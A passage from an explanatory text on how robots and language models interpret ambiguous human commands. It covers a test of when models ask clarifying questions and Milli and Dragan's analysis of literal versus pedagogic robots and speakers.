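A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. If a model guesses correctly with probability p, a guess earns 20p − 10 points on average, while asking and then building correctly earns 5. The model should therefore ask when p is below 75%. So it should always guess with the first speaker and, once it has learned the pattern, always ask the second.

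None of the three models did this. GPT-5.1 asked both speakers almost no questions and got 73% of the structures right. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked each speaker about 12 questions, nearly one for every incomplete instruction, and got 86% right. Claude Opus 4.5 asked the reliable speaker 8.5 questions and the other speaker 9.5, and got 89% right.

Yet in a separate test where the models rated their own confidence, GPT-5.1 and Gemini were clearly less confident about the second speaker's incomplete instructions and no less confident about the complete ones. They didn't act on this difference. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result suggests that a robot that can report its uncertainty may not use it to decide when to ask.

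### When people choose commands for the robot

So far, the person's words have depended on their plan but not on how the robot will interpret them. People who know a robot often choose their words with its interpretation in mind.

With β = 1, the car in the earlier example responds to a first order of "fast" by driving at medium speed. Suppose the passenger likes medium speed and concludes that saying "fast" is the way to get it. They say "fast" again on the second trip, and the car again drives at medium speed. But the car treats each order as sincere, so after the third one it assigns a 74% probability to the passenger being in a hurry and drives fast.

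The car could allow for this by assuming that passengers exaggerate. But it would then drive too slowly for a hurried passenger who really means "fast", however often they repeated the command.

Milli and Dragan analyze this dilemma with two kinds of people and two kinds of robot. A literal person pursues the goal, while a pedagogic person acts so that a literal robot will infer the goal. A literal robot is designed to interpret the first kind of person, and a pedagogic robot the second.

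For example, suppose a drawer holds two red keys, one of them rusty, the person is equally likely to need either, and the scoring is the same as in the block-building test. A literal person uses any true description, so they call the rusty key "the red key" half the time and "the rusty key" the other half. A pedagogic person always calls it "the rusty key". Both call the clean key "the red key".

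When a literal robot hears "the red key", it is 67% sure that the person means the clean one, so it asks. A pedagogic robot is certain and fetches the clean key at once. The average scores are:

| Person | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedagogic | 7.5 | 10 |
| Literal | 6.25 | 5 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order, apart from ties, in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. With a pedagogic person, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one because it is the best response to that person. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one because the pedagogic person acts to help that robot. The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so the worst pair is a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

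This makes the literal robot safer in the worst case but doesn't settle which robot a designer should choose. In the key example, the pedagogic robot gains 2.5 points with a pedagogic person and loses 1.25 with a literal one, so it does better on average if more than a third of people are pedagogic.

Experimental data strengthen the case for the literal robot. Milli and Dragan reanalyzed paths that 60 people had taken through a grid, where each of three tile colors could be safe or deduct points. Some participants only had to score well. Others knew that a learner would watch their path, and they tended to visit several safe colors and sometimes walked in loops over safe tiles. The pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one even with the people who were trying to teach, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. It had done better than the literal robot with simulated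 teachers.

One reason is that people differ, and the pedagogic model better described only 70% of those who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But 90% would still have beaten the literal robot, so real teachers must also have differed from the model in other ways.

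Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people didn't help. Milli and Dragan explain that a model can be better for predicting what people do but worse for inferring what they want. In their example of nine observations, one model gives the observed behavior four times the probability that another does, but gives the nine true goals a joint probability of 12.5%, compared with 14.8% under the other model. (The paper misprints an exponent in the second probability, but the claim is correct.) A designer who tunes β or a language model to predict people's commands should therefore also check how often the robot identifies the right goal.

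These experiments used paths rather than sentences, and the result doesn't mean that a robot should take words at face value. CLIPS is closer to a literal robot in Milli and Dragan's sense, but it still uses context to interpret ambiguous sentences. It is closer to literal because it assumes the speaker picks at random which parts of the plan to mention, without choosing the words that would best distinguish one goal from another.

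People also adapt to robots when they steer them with hand controls. Javdani and colleagues assume that people steer as if they had no help, but some of their participants let the arm drift towards the objects and pushed only to correct it. If the arm drifts left and someone pushes right just to slow it down, the robot will treat the push as a step towards the bottle. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) includes adaptation in the model, and its robot tries to guide people towards a more effective strategy, sometimes against their preference, while keeping their trust.

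Milli and Dragan suggest making the robot easier to teach instead of giving it a more complex model of the person. The car could say, "I'll drive at medium speed, because I think you'd prefer it. Say 'medium' if that's right." The passenger would then have no reason to say "fast" on the next trip.
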